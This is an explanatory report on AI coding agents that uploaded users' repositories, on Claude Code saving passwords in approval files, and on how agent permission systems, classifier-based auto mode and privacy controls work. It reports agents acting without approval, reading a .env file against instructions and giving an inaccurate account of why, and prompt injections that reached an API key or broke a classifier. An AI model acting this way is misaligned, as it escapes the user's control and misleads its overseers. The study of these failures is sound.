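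With the training switch off, xAI's server still sent the program a settings message that read "trace_upload_enabled: true". Users don't normally see this message, but it is consistent with the other evidence that the switch had no effect on uploading.

An upload that includes Git history is more sensitive than a copy of the current files because it can contain passwords that were later deleted. If a developer commits a database password in March and deletes it in April, Git keeps the March version, so a bundle uploaded in July would include the password. The Hacker News advised Grok Build users to replace any password or access key in their Git history or current files.

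### Corrections and limits

cereblab first reached the opposite conclusion, that the large uploads failed and the program deleted them locally. That was based on a tool that measured the network use of one process and showed less than 1 MB. The tool had missed a separate upload process and transfers that went straight to Google's storage servers. cereblab retracted the conclusion after capturing the requests themselves.

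An early draft also treated the emptying of Grok Build's upload queue as evidence that the data had been uploaded. cereblab withdrew that claim too, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or the program gives up on it. The final report relies on recorded requests that the server accepted.

Besides the question of training, cereblab listed other limits of the tests:

- They did not cover every account type and configuration, so some setting might have stopped the upload.
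- cereblab had looked for a description of the upload in the installation and quickstart materials, not in all of xAI's documentation.
- Only the log from the 12 GB session survived. cereblab had watched smaller repositories upload but had not kept those records.
- The fake passwords did not look like real access keys, so the program might have a filter that recognizes real ones.

The tests also did not cover files that Git is set to ignore, a common way to protect passwords. The Hacker News notes that a Git bundle would not include an ignored file that was never committed. That protects a well-organized project, but it may not help someone who starts the agent in the wrong folder. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran the agent in their home directory and reported that it uploaded their SSH keys, password manager database and photos.

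Some outside evidence supports that report. A developer called wetlink, commenting under cereblab's analysis, checked the logs of the same version on another Mac and found 339 uploads queued from four locations, one of which was a user's entire home directory. A queued upload is weaker evidence than an accepted one, but it shows that the program had prepared to send the data.

### What xAI changed

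Grok Build stopped uploading repositories on July 13, although the program had not been updated. cereblab retested version 0.2.93 six times and saw no storage requests. xAI's server was now sending the instruction "disable_codebase_upload: true", which another developer also received. According to The Hacker News, a separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could have turned uploads back on from its servers.

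The company, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, pointed consumers to the /privacy command, which it said disables data retention and deletes data that Grok Build has already sent. cereblab captured the traffic again and found that /privacy changed retention but did not limit what Grok Build sent.

In a reply quoted by CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), cereblab pointed out that the instruction from the server had stopped uploads for everyone, whether or not they had opted out. A developer who ran /privacy on July 14 and saw that uploads had stopped could easily have credited the command by mistake. cereblab also argued that uploading should be off by default.

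Elon Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Two days later, the company announced that it had turned off default retention for all Grok Build users from July 12. In the same announcement, it referred to "all retained data deleted" but also said it was still deleting data, so it isn't clear whether the deletion was complete.

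xAI may well have deleted everything, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed it, so former Grok Build users have only the company's word. Arize noted in July that nobody had independently audited the deletion, and CBINEWS reported that outsiders could not verify it. *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, a September account of the case by 林 and 郑, still cites only Musk's promise.

xAI also published Grok Build's source code on July 15. Willison found remains of the upload system in it, including a function that now always returns an error. The code arrived as a single commit (one saved version), so it did not show how the upload had developed, and published client code can't show what happened to data already on xAI's servers.

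### Whether xAI respected users' choices

In its July 15 announcement, the company said that in the earlier period, "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". Gergely reports that Musk had also written that "your privacy settings are always respected".

Whether these claims contradict cereblab's test depends on which settings the company meant. "Improve the model" controls only training, and nobody has shown that xAI trained on code from people who had turned it off.

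wetlink found that adding "disable_codebase_upload = true" to Grok Build's configuration file blocked whole-repository uploads, even when wetlink tried to force them on with another setting. A developer who had added that line before July would probably have kept the repository private, as xAI's statement implies. However, an ordinary user was unlikely to know about the setting, since cereblab had tested the product closely without finding a way to disable uploading.

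wetlink made a mistake along the way that shows how easily a tester can report a malfunction that isn't there. At first wetlink wrote that Grok Build silently ignored two other privacy entries in the configuration file. In fact, settings in the computer's environment (values that programs read when they start) had overridden the file during the test. With those removed, both entries worked, and wetlink posted a correction.

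xAI has explained less about why it collected the repositories. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging, which is plausible for a record of what the agent did before it crashed. Gergely objects that debugging doesn't require a project's entire history or its password files. According to The Hacker News, xAI also did not say how long it had kept the repositories or how many users were affected.

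### ZCode and the 313 MB archive

The second case involves ZCode, a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), published on September 18, describes how a developer who was short of disk space found more than 700 MB of data in the program's folder. The data included a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project and a small status file that recorded 564 failed attempts to upload the archive.

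ferstar then used client reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does by examining the copy installed on the user's computer. The code showed how ZCode handled each snapshot:

1. ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload and for an encryption key.
2. It packed the project into an archive and encrypted it on the developer's computer.
3. It sent the archive directly to storage rented from Alibaba Cloud.
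4. Alibaba's storage service notified Z.ai that the archive had arrived.

The key from Z.ai was a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. Decryption requires the matching private key, which stayed on Z.ai's servers, so neither ferstar nor ZCode could open an archive of ferstar's own project.

This design would also have hidden the archive's contents from a traffic capture, because a proxy removes the connection's encryption but not the archive's own. Searching the traffic for canaries would find nothing, even if the archive contained every planted file. ferstar knew what was in the archive only because ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the archive's 42,411 files on the disk.

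The project's .git folder, where Git keeps its history and related data, made up 86.6% of the archive by size. More than half of the total was a cache of large files. According to 林 and 郑, ZCode had a filter to exclude password files and anything over 1 MB, but it accepted the .git folder before the filter ran. A key that a developer had committed and later deleted could therefore still be in the archive.

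### Two switches that did not stop the packaging

DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) summarizes what ferstar found by comparing two seemingly relevant ZCode switches with the code. One, whose Chinese name means "optimize experience", controlled whether Z.ai could train on the data. The other, "repository snapshot indexing", controlled whether Z.ai's server indexed snapshots it had already received.

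With both switches off, ZCode still packed projects and tried to upload them. The code that did this loaded at every start and required only that the user be logged in. It took a snapshot before each prompt and after each completed task, up to 62 times in one active session. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode made a new one within half an hour. ferstar eventually stopped it by locking the folder so no program could write to it.

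The table compares the controls in the two products.

| Product | Setting | What it governed | Stopped whole projects from leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | "Improve the model" | Training | No |
| Grok Build | /privacy | Retention | No |
| Grok Build | "disable_codebase_upload" in the configuration file | Sending | Yes |
| ZCode | "Optimize experience" | Training | No |
| ZCode | "Repository snapshot indexing" | Indexing on Z.ai's server | No |

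The indexing switch was easier to misread than either training switch because its name mentions repository snapshots. A developer who turned it off would reasonably expect ZCode to stop taking them. On ferstar's reading of the code, the switch affected only what happened after the snapshot had reached Z.ai. That makes it a wrong-stage gap, like the training switch in Grok Build.

The uploading was also poorly disclosed. DoNews reported that ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submitted in conversation, but did not mention background copies of a whole project. 林 and 郑 add that, under the policy, users would get a separate notice and request for consent if a new feature collected information for an unrelated purpose. Users could hardly agree to collection they had not heard of, though Z.ai could argue that this promise did not apply because backing up a project is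 related to helping someone edit it.

### Evidence that Z.ai's server accepted a snapshot

ferstar's 313 MB archive never left the computer. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако*, attributes the 564 failures to a size limit. Some coverage got this wrong. The summary line above Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, described the archive as uploaded, although the article itself made clear that it was still waiting.

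The developer Feng Ruohang repeated ferstar's checks on his own Mac and found snapshot records for four projects. 林 and 郑 report that at least one contained a mark that the program's code creates only after Z.ai's server confirms receiving the snapshot. Without evidence of a successful upload, Z.ai could have argued that the system had never worked. Stan gives a higher figure, citing a South China Morning Post report that Feng had seen at least three files uploaded.

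A later article, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026), reports that a smaller upload from ferstar's side, a snapshot of a public repository with 538 files, had also reached the server.

Feng and ferstar's evidence is less direct than cereblab's because they had ZCode's own record that uploads succeeded, while cereblab had the uploaded data and could open it. But a program is unlikely to log a receipt it never got, and Z.ai later acknowledged that repository data had been going to its cloud. It is still unknown how many users were affected and how much of their code reached Z.ai.

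Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a corporate user, made a broader accusation. In a letter described in *遭智谱ZCode上传公司数据，承明科技发函追责* (杨, 2026), the company said its own investigation had found that ZCode uploaded complete archives containing source code, database passwords and employees' personal information. The company demanded access logs and proof of deletion by October 10.

Chengming also questioned whether Z.ai had fixed the problem, because it had detected uploads in the early hours of September 18. Z.ai did not apologize until that evening, so it could have stopped the uploads in between. But the uploads do suggest that version 3.12.3, which Chengming dated to September 16, had not fixed the problem.

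### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai responded within hours. According to 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company blamed a feature called code repository indexing, which was meant to create an index on the user's computer. The index would let people return to an earlier point in a session, restore old versions of their code, and use Repo Wiki, a tool that writes a guide to a project. Z.ai said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, but that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. The feature was initially on by default after launch. Z.ai apologized, said it had fixed the problem, and gave all users an extra reset of their weekly usage limit.

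A cloud service that writes a guide to someone's code has to read the code, so the explanation covers part of what happened. It also answers ferstar's argument that a key only the server could use had a single purpose, to let Z.ai read the code whenever it wanted. A wiki generator on Z.ai's servers would need such a key too. The key doesn't fit the other features as well, because ZCode would need the server's help to open its own snapshot and restore an old version.

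ferstar had found that ZCode took snapshots before every prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki page. Z.ai also did not explain this, why an index on the user's computer required a copy in the cloud, or why the copies included Git history. DoNews reported that ZCode's documentation now states that Repo Wiki does not read .git files. If Z.ai published that statement before the uploads, the feature malfunctioned by breaking the company's own description. If Z.ai added it afterwards, it describes only the repaired version.

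ferstar found no switch that turned the feature off, although "on by default" also suggests that users had one. According to 林 and 郑, Feng's analysis showed that ZCode requested upload permission from the server at every prompt and took a snapshot only if the server granted it. Z.ai therefore controlled the feature, as xAI had controlled its own.

ZCode's changelog entry for version 3.12.2, dated September 16, listed a reduction in the memory used by repository snapshot uploads. 林 and 郑 report that Z.ai removed the entry after the dispute began. Engineers don't usually optimize something they don't know about, so the entry is good evidence that uploading was an intended function, though it doesn't show that anyone intended to collect so much.

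林 and 郑 consider whether Z.ai wanted the data for training. The snapshots could be valuable because they recorded a project before a prompt and after the agent's work, and Git history shows how people change code over time. However, a company that wanted training data would probably select prompts and edits, and would not pay to store hundreds of megabytes of cached files. 林 and 郑 think an aggressive product decision and careless engineering fit the evidence better than a deliberate plan to harvest code. That seems more likely, though only Z.ai's records could settle the question.

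### The September audits

On September 21, Z.ai published ZCode's source code and announced that version 3.14.0 no longer contained Repo Wiki or the snapshot system. It denied ever training on the data. 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026) reports the findings of two outside organizations that Z.ai had asked to check its work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in the cloud storage location that ZCode had used. The security company NSFOCUS found that Z.ai had deleted the location and everything in it, and that the new version had no function that could trigger a snapshot.

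This is more outside checking than xAI is known to have arranged. ferstar also independently confirmed, to Stan's satisfaction, that the upload code was gone from the published source. But the source's commit history had only two commits and began after the repair, so nobody could use it to trace how the old system had worked.

The audits mainly establish the state of one storage location after the dispute. Finding it empty then doesn't show when Z.ai deleted the snapshots. If Z.ai destroyed each one immediately, as it said on September 18, the location should have been nearly empty all along. But it would also be empty after the dispute if Z.ai deleted the snapshots only after ferstar's article, which would make its September 18 statement wrong.

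虎嗅网's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) notes that outsiders also can't tell whether copies of the data survived in backups. Z.ai promised to publish a full report, but as of September 24 it had not released the complete audits or said whether anyone had opened the snapshots, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). Access logs would help show whether anyone had, if Z.ai kept them.

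### What other coding agents send

cereblab ran a similar traffic test on three competing products, and Arize compared five agents by reading their documentation in July 2026. The table puts the two together. A dash means that the product was not in that comparison.

| Agent | cereblab's traffic test | Arize on sending more than the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No repository bundle | No |
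| Codex | No repository bundle | No |
| Gemini CLI | No bundle while idle; a usage limit cut short the realistic test | – |
| Cursor | – | Yes, for indexing, which Cursor discloses |
| GitHub Copilot | – | No |
| Grok Build | Whole repository | Yes, undisclosed; off since July 13 |

The traffic results deserve more weight than comparisons based on setup documents. Grok Build's upload was missing from the setup materials cereblab read, so a comparison based on such documents could have missed it a month earlier. Arize also sells software for monitoring AI agents and recommends its own tool in the article, though that gives it little reason to favor Grok Build's competitors.

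Even a clean traffic test covers only the version tested and the server's instructions at the time. Grok Build changed its behavior overnight without an update, and it could change back just as easily. 林 and 郑 report that Claude Code checks Anthropic's servers for new configuration every hour. A developer who depends on a test result would have to repeat the test regularly, and wetlink published a script that repeats it for Grok Build after each update.

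Testers can also miss data they aren't looking for. 林 and 郑 write that Claude Code once read signs of a user's location and network setup, such as a Chinese time zone or a proxy address, and encoded the result in barely visible characters in the instructions it sent to the model. An Anthropic engineer later confirmed that this was a deliberate experiment to detect account abuse and attempts to copy the model. Because the data was tiny compared with a repository, contained no code, and traveled in the model channel, a search for planted file contents or unusually large uploads would not have found it.

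## Agent permissions: approvals, standing rules and "don't ask again"

Permission rules limit what a coding agent can do on the computer, which none of the menu switches in Grok Build or ZCode did. Before running a command, an agent usually asks the developer for approval. She can allow the command once, allow it from then on, or refuse. If she allows it from then on, the program has to store her choice as a rule and apply it later, when she may not be watching.

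### From a click to a rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides this process into three steps. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and then tried five commercial agents.

1. Specification: the user states what she wants. She may pick from fixed options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", write a sentence, or write a formal rule. Some systems never ask her.
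2. Derivation: the product turns her choice into an internal rule. It can store the choice exactly, translate it with ordinary code, or have an AI model interpret it. In some systems, a model guesses the rule from the task.
3. Enforcement: something checks what the agent does against the rule.

Suppose a man tells his AI assistant, "Don't send anything to my ex-wife without asking me." The model has to work out which address is hers and whether "anything" includes a calendar invitation. If it picks the wrong address, the product may ask before every message to that address and send messages to his ex-wife without asking. A fixed option such as "Ask before sending email" leaves less room for that mistake, but he then has to approve every email.

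Enforcement differs even more between products.

| What enforces the rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | The program compares a command with a stored list | Covers only the tools and cases the code checks |
| The user | A prompt before each email | People stop reading |
| Another AI model | A classifier reviews each action | Can misjudge an action or follow hostile text |
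| The agent's own compliance | A written instruction not to open a file | Nothing stops the agent if it doesn't comply |

The last row is easy to overlook because instructions look like rules. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes an agent that read a .env file even though the project's instruction file told it not to.

All four methods restrict the agent, but the company that runs it may still receive what the agent reads. Only one of the 21 proposals, a system called GAAP, was designed to protect data from the provider as well.

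### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner tested the agents in late May and early June 2026, using new accounts in clean environments. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They repeated the same tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had really lost it.

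| Agent | What the user could set | Who approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Fixed options | The user, every time |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for the remote browser | Nobody, in the actions tested |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | The user, but sometimes a model |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent) | Fixed options | The user, when Cowork first asked |
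| Codex | Fixed options and an automatic reviewer | The user, or a model if she turned the reviewer on |

In agent mode, ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote machine. The researchers found no way to set a policy for that browser. ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking, although it needed permission to do this elsewhere. A person who has answered ChatGPT's requests to use Gmail in an ordinary chat could easily assume that it will ask in agent mode too.

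With the "Needs approval" setting selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request tagged "approvalRequired: false". When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt, but the log is better evidence than that answer. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

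In Anthropic's defense, the researchers had asked for the draft, and an unsent draft does little harm. But people who choose "Needs approval" have usually asked for the task too. They want the agent to ask before it acts in case it has misunderstood them. The behavior contradicts the label, so it looks like a malfunction. Users could avoid it only by blocking the tool, because the only other choice was "Always allow".

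Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to revoke a session's permission to delete files once a user had granted it. When Cowork asked for that permission, its warning suggested that starting a new task would end it. New sessions did start without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and could still delete files if someone reopened it. To remove that access, a user would have to rely on the operating system or uninstall Cowork.

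Codex handled automatic review more openly. Its reviewer was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. But it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let a model approve file edits while still making decisions about email herself.

### "Yes, and don't ask again"

Claude Code's standing approvals can also save passwords to disk. When a developer asks it to look something up in a test database, Claude Code may propose a command that contains the database password, because the command won't work without it (Cornelißen, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, 2026). If the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a permission rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a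 general pattern but often the whole command, including the password.

A rule that saves the exact command allows nothing she hasn't seen, but it is more likely to contain the password than a less precise rule. A slightly different command may also bring up another prompt and add another line to the file. About one in ten files over 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

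Those figures come from the security company Apiiro, which searched public GitHub repositories from November 1 to 3, 2026. The table combines Apiiro's counts as reported by Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011* and by Cornelißen.

| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories |
| Copies with a real secret | 1,122 (1.1%) |
| Different secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
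| Additional secrets found only in Git history | 734, in 509 repositories |
| Shared project settings files with a secret | 298 |
| All secrets, including those in history and saved agent transcripts | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys that let services access databases at Supabase, a hosting company. Apiiro identified 63 organizations among the owners.

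Apiiro counted something as a real secret if it either had the format of a known provider's key or was a password next to a public server address, and if an AI reviewer also accepted it. The company did not test any of the secrets, so some may have expired. One organization it notified confirmed that its key still worked.

The 1.1% is a share of public files. Most developers presumably never publish this file, so the figure doesn't show what proportion of Claude Code users have exposed a password. It also leaves out private repositories, where a password may be visible to colleagues who shouldn't have it.

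Others had noticed the problem earlier. A security specialist writing for ironPeak had approved commands after glancing at them "for half a second" and later found the file, with database passwords in it, in a repository. Lakera, another security company, looked for the file in npm packages, bundles of JavaScript code that developers publish for others to install. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first spotting it there.

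Lakera searched about 46,500 packages and found 428 copies of the file, 33 of which contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is one in 13, about seven times the share in Apiiro's search. The two companies may have defined a secret differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that npm packages are riskier.

Apiiro reproduced the behavior with recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests the cause is how Claude Code saves approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code wrote complete commands to a project file by default.

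### How a local file reached GitHub

When Claude Code creates the file, it adds an entry to the developer's global Git ignore list to try to keep the file private. The entry tells Git on that computer to leave the file out of repositories. Claude Code doesn't change the project's own .gitignore file, which would carry the protection to other computers, so the file may be unprotected if someone copies the project to another machine or later turns the folder into a Git repository.

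An ignore entry also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. If a developer carelessly commits the file that stores approvals, Claude Code keeps adding new approvals to it without warning that the next commit could include them.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the findings on Hacker News on November 7. He wrote that these settings files should almost never go into a repository, and that the exposed copies appeared when "the files were manually created and checked in". Apiiro's evidence partly conflicts with his account. Of the 1,105 repositories with a real secret that it traced, 539 (49%) had a commit co-authored by Claude that changed the file. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's commit instructions warn about .env and credentials.json but not about its own settings file.

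A commit co-authored by Claude doesn't show that Claude decided to include the file. The developer may have asked it to commit everything, and the commit that changed the file may not be the one that added the password. In the other half of the repositories, Apiiro found no commit co-authored by Claude. Reed concludes that neither account establishes how each copy reached GitHub. Both probably happened often. A developer who says "commit this" could reasonably expect the agent to leave out a file that it had filled with passwords.

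Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands and said the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". The team planned to try a basic secret scanner. It also planned for such cases to be caught by auto mode, which lets a model handle approvals. He gave no date. Apiiro counted four earlier reports to Anthropic, the first in August 2025. None had received an answer, and three had closed automatically.

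A basic scanner would help only partly. Apiiro ran two widely used ones on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564 and the other 643, while 215 files got past both. Scanners often look for the recognizable formats of particular companies' keys, so they can miss a database password in a command, which can be an ordinary word.

The button stopped the prompts, as labeled, but few people would expect a choice about permission to have the side effect of putting the password in the file. Claude Code may also have malfunctioned, since TechSpot mentions bug reports that the file sometimes had no ignore entry at all. If those reports referred to the global list, Claude Code was not doing what Anthropic's documentation says.

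Developers can avoid the problem by storing a password in an environment variable and putting only the variable's name in the command. Claude Code then saves the name instead of the password. Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of complete commands. A pattern contains no password, but it permits every command that matches it, including some the developer has never seen.

Anyone who has already published a secret needs to replace it, since deleting the file doesn't remove it from Git history or from other people's copies. Many owners apparently don't. Reed cites Truffle Security's finding that 81% of the leaked keys it reported last year still worked six months later. Even a settings file that never leaves the computer stores the password in plain text, where malware can find it.

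### Restrictions that covered only one route

Claude Code's file rules have a similar weakness to ChatGPT's Gmail permissions. Anthropic's documentation warns that the rules don't cover every program that can read a file. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, jankovd ran into this limit with a shell command and found that the sandbox helped but didn't fully fix the problem.

Microsoft found a more serious gap in Claude Code Action, a version of Claude Code that runs automatically in GitHub projects. It may process issues and comments written by strangers, which can contain prompt injections (hidden instructions intended to take over the agent). *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that Claude Code Action removed secrets from the environment of its shell commands but did not isolate the Read tool in the same way. The Read tool could therefore open a system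 file containing the project's Anthropic API key.

The developer correctly understood that the product was supposed to keep the key from the agent, but one of the product's own tools could still get it. After Microsoft reported the problem privately, Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.128 by blocking access to sensitive system files of that type. Microsoft still advises treating such workflows as high-risk if they handle strangers' text and have access to secrets.

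Michael and Roesner see the same weakness in the research literature. Eleven of the 21 proposals specify rules with some mathematical precision, but none proves that the code enforcing them is correct. A precise rule against reading a key wouldn't have helped in Microsoft's case if the Read tool never checked it.

### What people understand when they approve

Even a prompt that works perfectly depends on the person answering it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants mostly understood what an agent did from what they could inspect, such as changed files, logs and the agent's displayed reasoning, but were less sure how it used data and what it did in the background.

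When an agent asked for permission, people considered the risk, how much the action could affect, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable allowing limited, low-risk actions and more reluctant to allow actions that involved sensitive data, administrator rights, deletion or anything outside the task. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and how important the work was.

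These are sensible criteria, but the study relies on people's own accounts of what they did. The participants were also fairly experienced. About 70% of those surveyed had worked in IT for at least six years, and the researchers found interviewees partly through their own professional network. If people with this background are unsure what an agent does in the background, someone using Cowork to tidy a folder of tax documents probably knows less.

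Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as lasting preferences, since people may click "yes" because they are tired. The same concern applies to some research proposals, including a system reviewed by Michael and Roesner that predicts a user's permissions from her past decisions. It could treat approvals she gave out of fatigue as her preferences. "Don't ask again" at least requires a separate choice, though a tired user may choose it just to stop the prompts.

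People discussing approval fatigue sometimes say that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure presumably comes from Anthropic, since only the company could count prompts across its users. It doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a developer who read every one would also approve 93% if that share were harmless. To measure fatigue, a study would have to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

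Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Yan compared approving each action, having a model review the actions, and writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods.

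One possible reason is that a person writing rules in advance has to imagine what might go wrong, while a prompt shows the actual action. A rule about consequences also works only if the system recognizes an action's consequences. For example, "Ask me before deleting anything important" fails if the agent treats an old folder of photos as unimportant.

Approving each action did better than writing rules, but many participants still approved actions they should have refused. They had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. They were supervising a simulation, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and might have been more careful with their own files.

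Fewer and better-timed questions might help. In another study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. Their preference doesn't show that this is safer, but an agent that asks before it deletes a folder gives the user a chance to prevent the loss, which a review afterwards may not.

### When a classifier approves instead

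Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for moving decisions to a model. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who face constant prompts "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Previously, users could reduce the prompts only by setting up the sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure, or by turning off permission checks altogether, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

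In auto mode, a third option, a separate classifier model reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Willison, the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the task, involve systems it doesn't recognize as trusted, or seem to come from hostile text in a file or web page. Anthropic supplies a long list of default filters, which users can display and add to.

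Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On August 13, Claude Code would ask a Pro developer who had never opened the permission settings before it ran most commands. In a new session the next day, a model would make those decisions instead. A week later, she may still think the lack of prompts means the agent has done nothing that needed her approval.

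The case for the new default is fairly strong if people were hardly reading the prompts. In a made-up example, an agent takes 500 actions in a week, five of them harmful. A developer who reads every prompt might stop four of the harmful actions, while one who has begun to skim might stop only one. A classifier that stops three would protect the second developer better than the prompts did, but the first one worse. Yan's results suggest that many people resemble the second developer.

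Cherny recommends auto mode and says it is significantly safer in practice than approving commands by hand. Cat Wu of Anthropic said that almost everyone at the company uses it, and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". But Anthropic employees know the product unusually well, so their experience may not apply to other users. Cornelißen doubts that auto mode solves every problem and points to an August report about a prompt injection that broke it. The report's headline gave figures of 0% in testing and 80% under attack.

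A tired developer who skims makes scattered mistakes, but thousands of users may rely on the same classifier. An attacker can practice against it until they find a method that may work on many of those users. Michael and Roesner note that attackers who adapt to AI reviewers can defeat them. A classifier can also give different answers to the same command, whereas fixed code always gives the same one.

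Auto mode doesn't solve the password problem either. A Hacker News reader pointed out that it can still ask about a sensitive command and then save the answer in the settings file. Cherny called this a "good catch". Reed would keep a person involved for any command that uses a password or key, and suggests developers run such commands themselves.

Researchers have not yet produced a system that removes the trade-off. Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 proposals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Each quality appeared in more than half of the proposals, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the commercial agents do.

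In the meantime, a product could have a classifier handle routine file edits, the operating system keep the agent out of folders it doesn't need, and the user answer questions about payments, deletions and passwords. Yan's experiment is a reason not to make users set up this division themselves. The company could make it the default and, on the day the default changes, tell users which questions they will no longer get.

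## Audits of documented settings

Michael and Roesner tested five agents by hand. Researchers who want to compare dozens of products usually read the companies' documents instead. A document audit is faster than testing and produces a list of the controls companies say they offer.

### How a document audit works

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited AI assistants and agent platforms in five steps:

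1. Choose products. The researchers took the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies, then added xAI and DeepSeek from a ranking of the most-visited chatbots. Four of these 22 companies had no suitable product. The other 18 had 30 between them.
2. Collect the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for each product.
3. List every control that lets a user, administrator or developer stop or limit a data practice or something the AI does.
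4. Classify each control by what it limits, such as training or ad personalization. This produced 32 types.
5. Have people check the pages and the types.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much of the searching and sorting. One agent looked for relevant pages, a second rechecked them, and the researchers then reviewed every page. The model sorted the controls twice and produced largely the same categories, which shows that it was consistent but doesn't rule out repeated mistakes.

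Human reviewers catch a wrong page more easily than a page the model failed to find. The researchers added pages by hand where a product's documentation looked thin, but they may still have missed some controls. They also worked from the United States and could not see everything behind logins or enterprise contracts, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

### 788 controls in 30 products

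The audit found 788 settings and actions, including 48 for ChatGPT and nine for DeepSeek. These counts don't measure how private a product is, because a product that does more with data needs more settings, and a company that writes longer help pages gives auditors more to count.

The table shows, for each of six common types of control, how many products had at least one documented. The totals differ because some types don't apply to every product.

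| Control | Products | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 | 64% | 46–79% |
| Opt out of training | 18 of 29 | 62% | 44–77% |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 | 48% | 31–66% |
| Opt out of analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% | 12–42% |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% |

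The intervals use the Wilson score, a method suited to small samples. If someone repeatedly drew 29 products at random from a large pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the pool's true share. The advertising result is therefore compatible with anything from about a third to two thirds of similar products offering an opt-out.

Kochar and colleagues took their 30 products from the top of rankings rather than at random, and 12 of them belong to Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI. Products from one company often share a privacy policy, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests. The uncertainty about AI products in general is therefore probably greater than the intervals show. The results for these 30 products have no sampling error, and the main risk there is that the researchers missed or misread a page.

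A product may also lack an opt-out because its company doesn't sell data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, for example, says "We don't sell your data" and that Claude has no ads. The 15 products without a documented advertising opt-out therefore don't all necessarily sell data. A similar explanation is less plausible for the human review figure, because Google and OpenAI both say that people may read chats.

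The default state is documented for 40% of controls overall, but for 19% of opt-outs that users make by sending the company a request. Account holders can often open a menu to see how a switch is set, but a request form has no switch to check, so the missing information matters more there.

### The researchers' starting point

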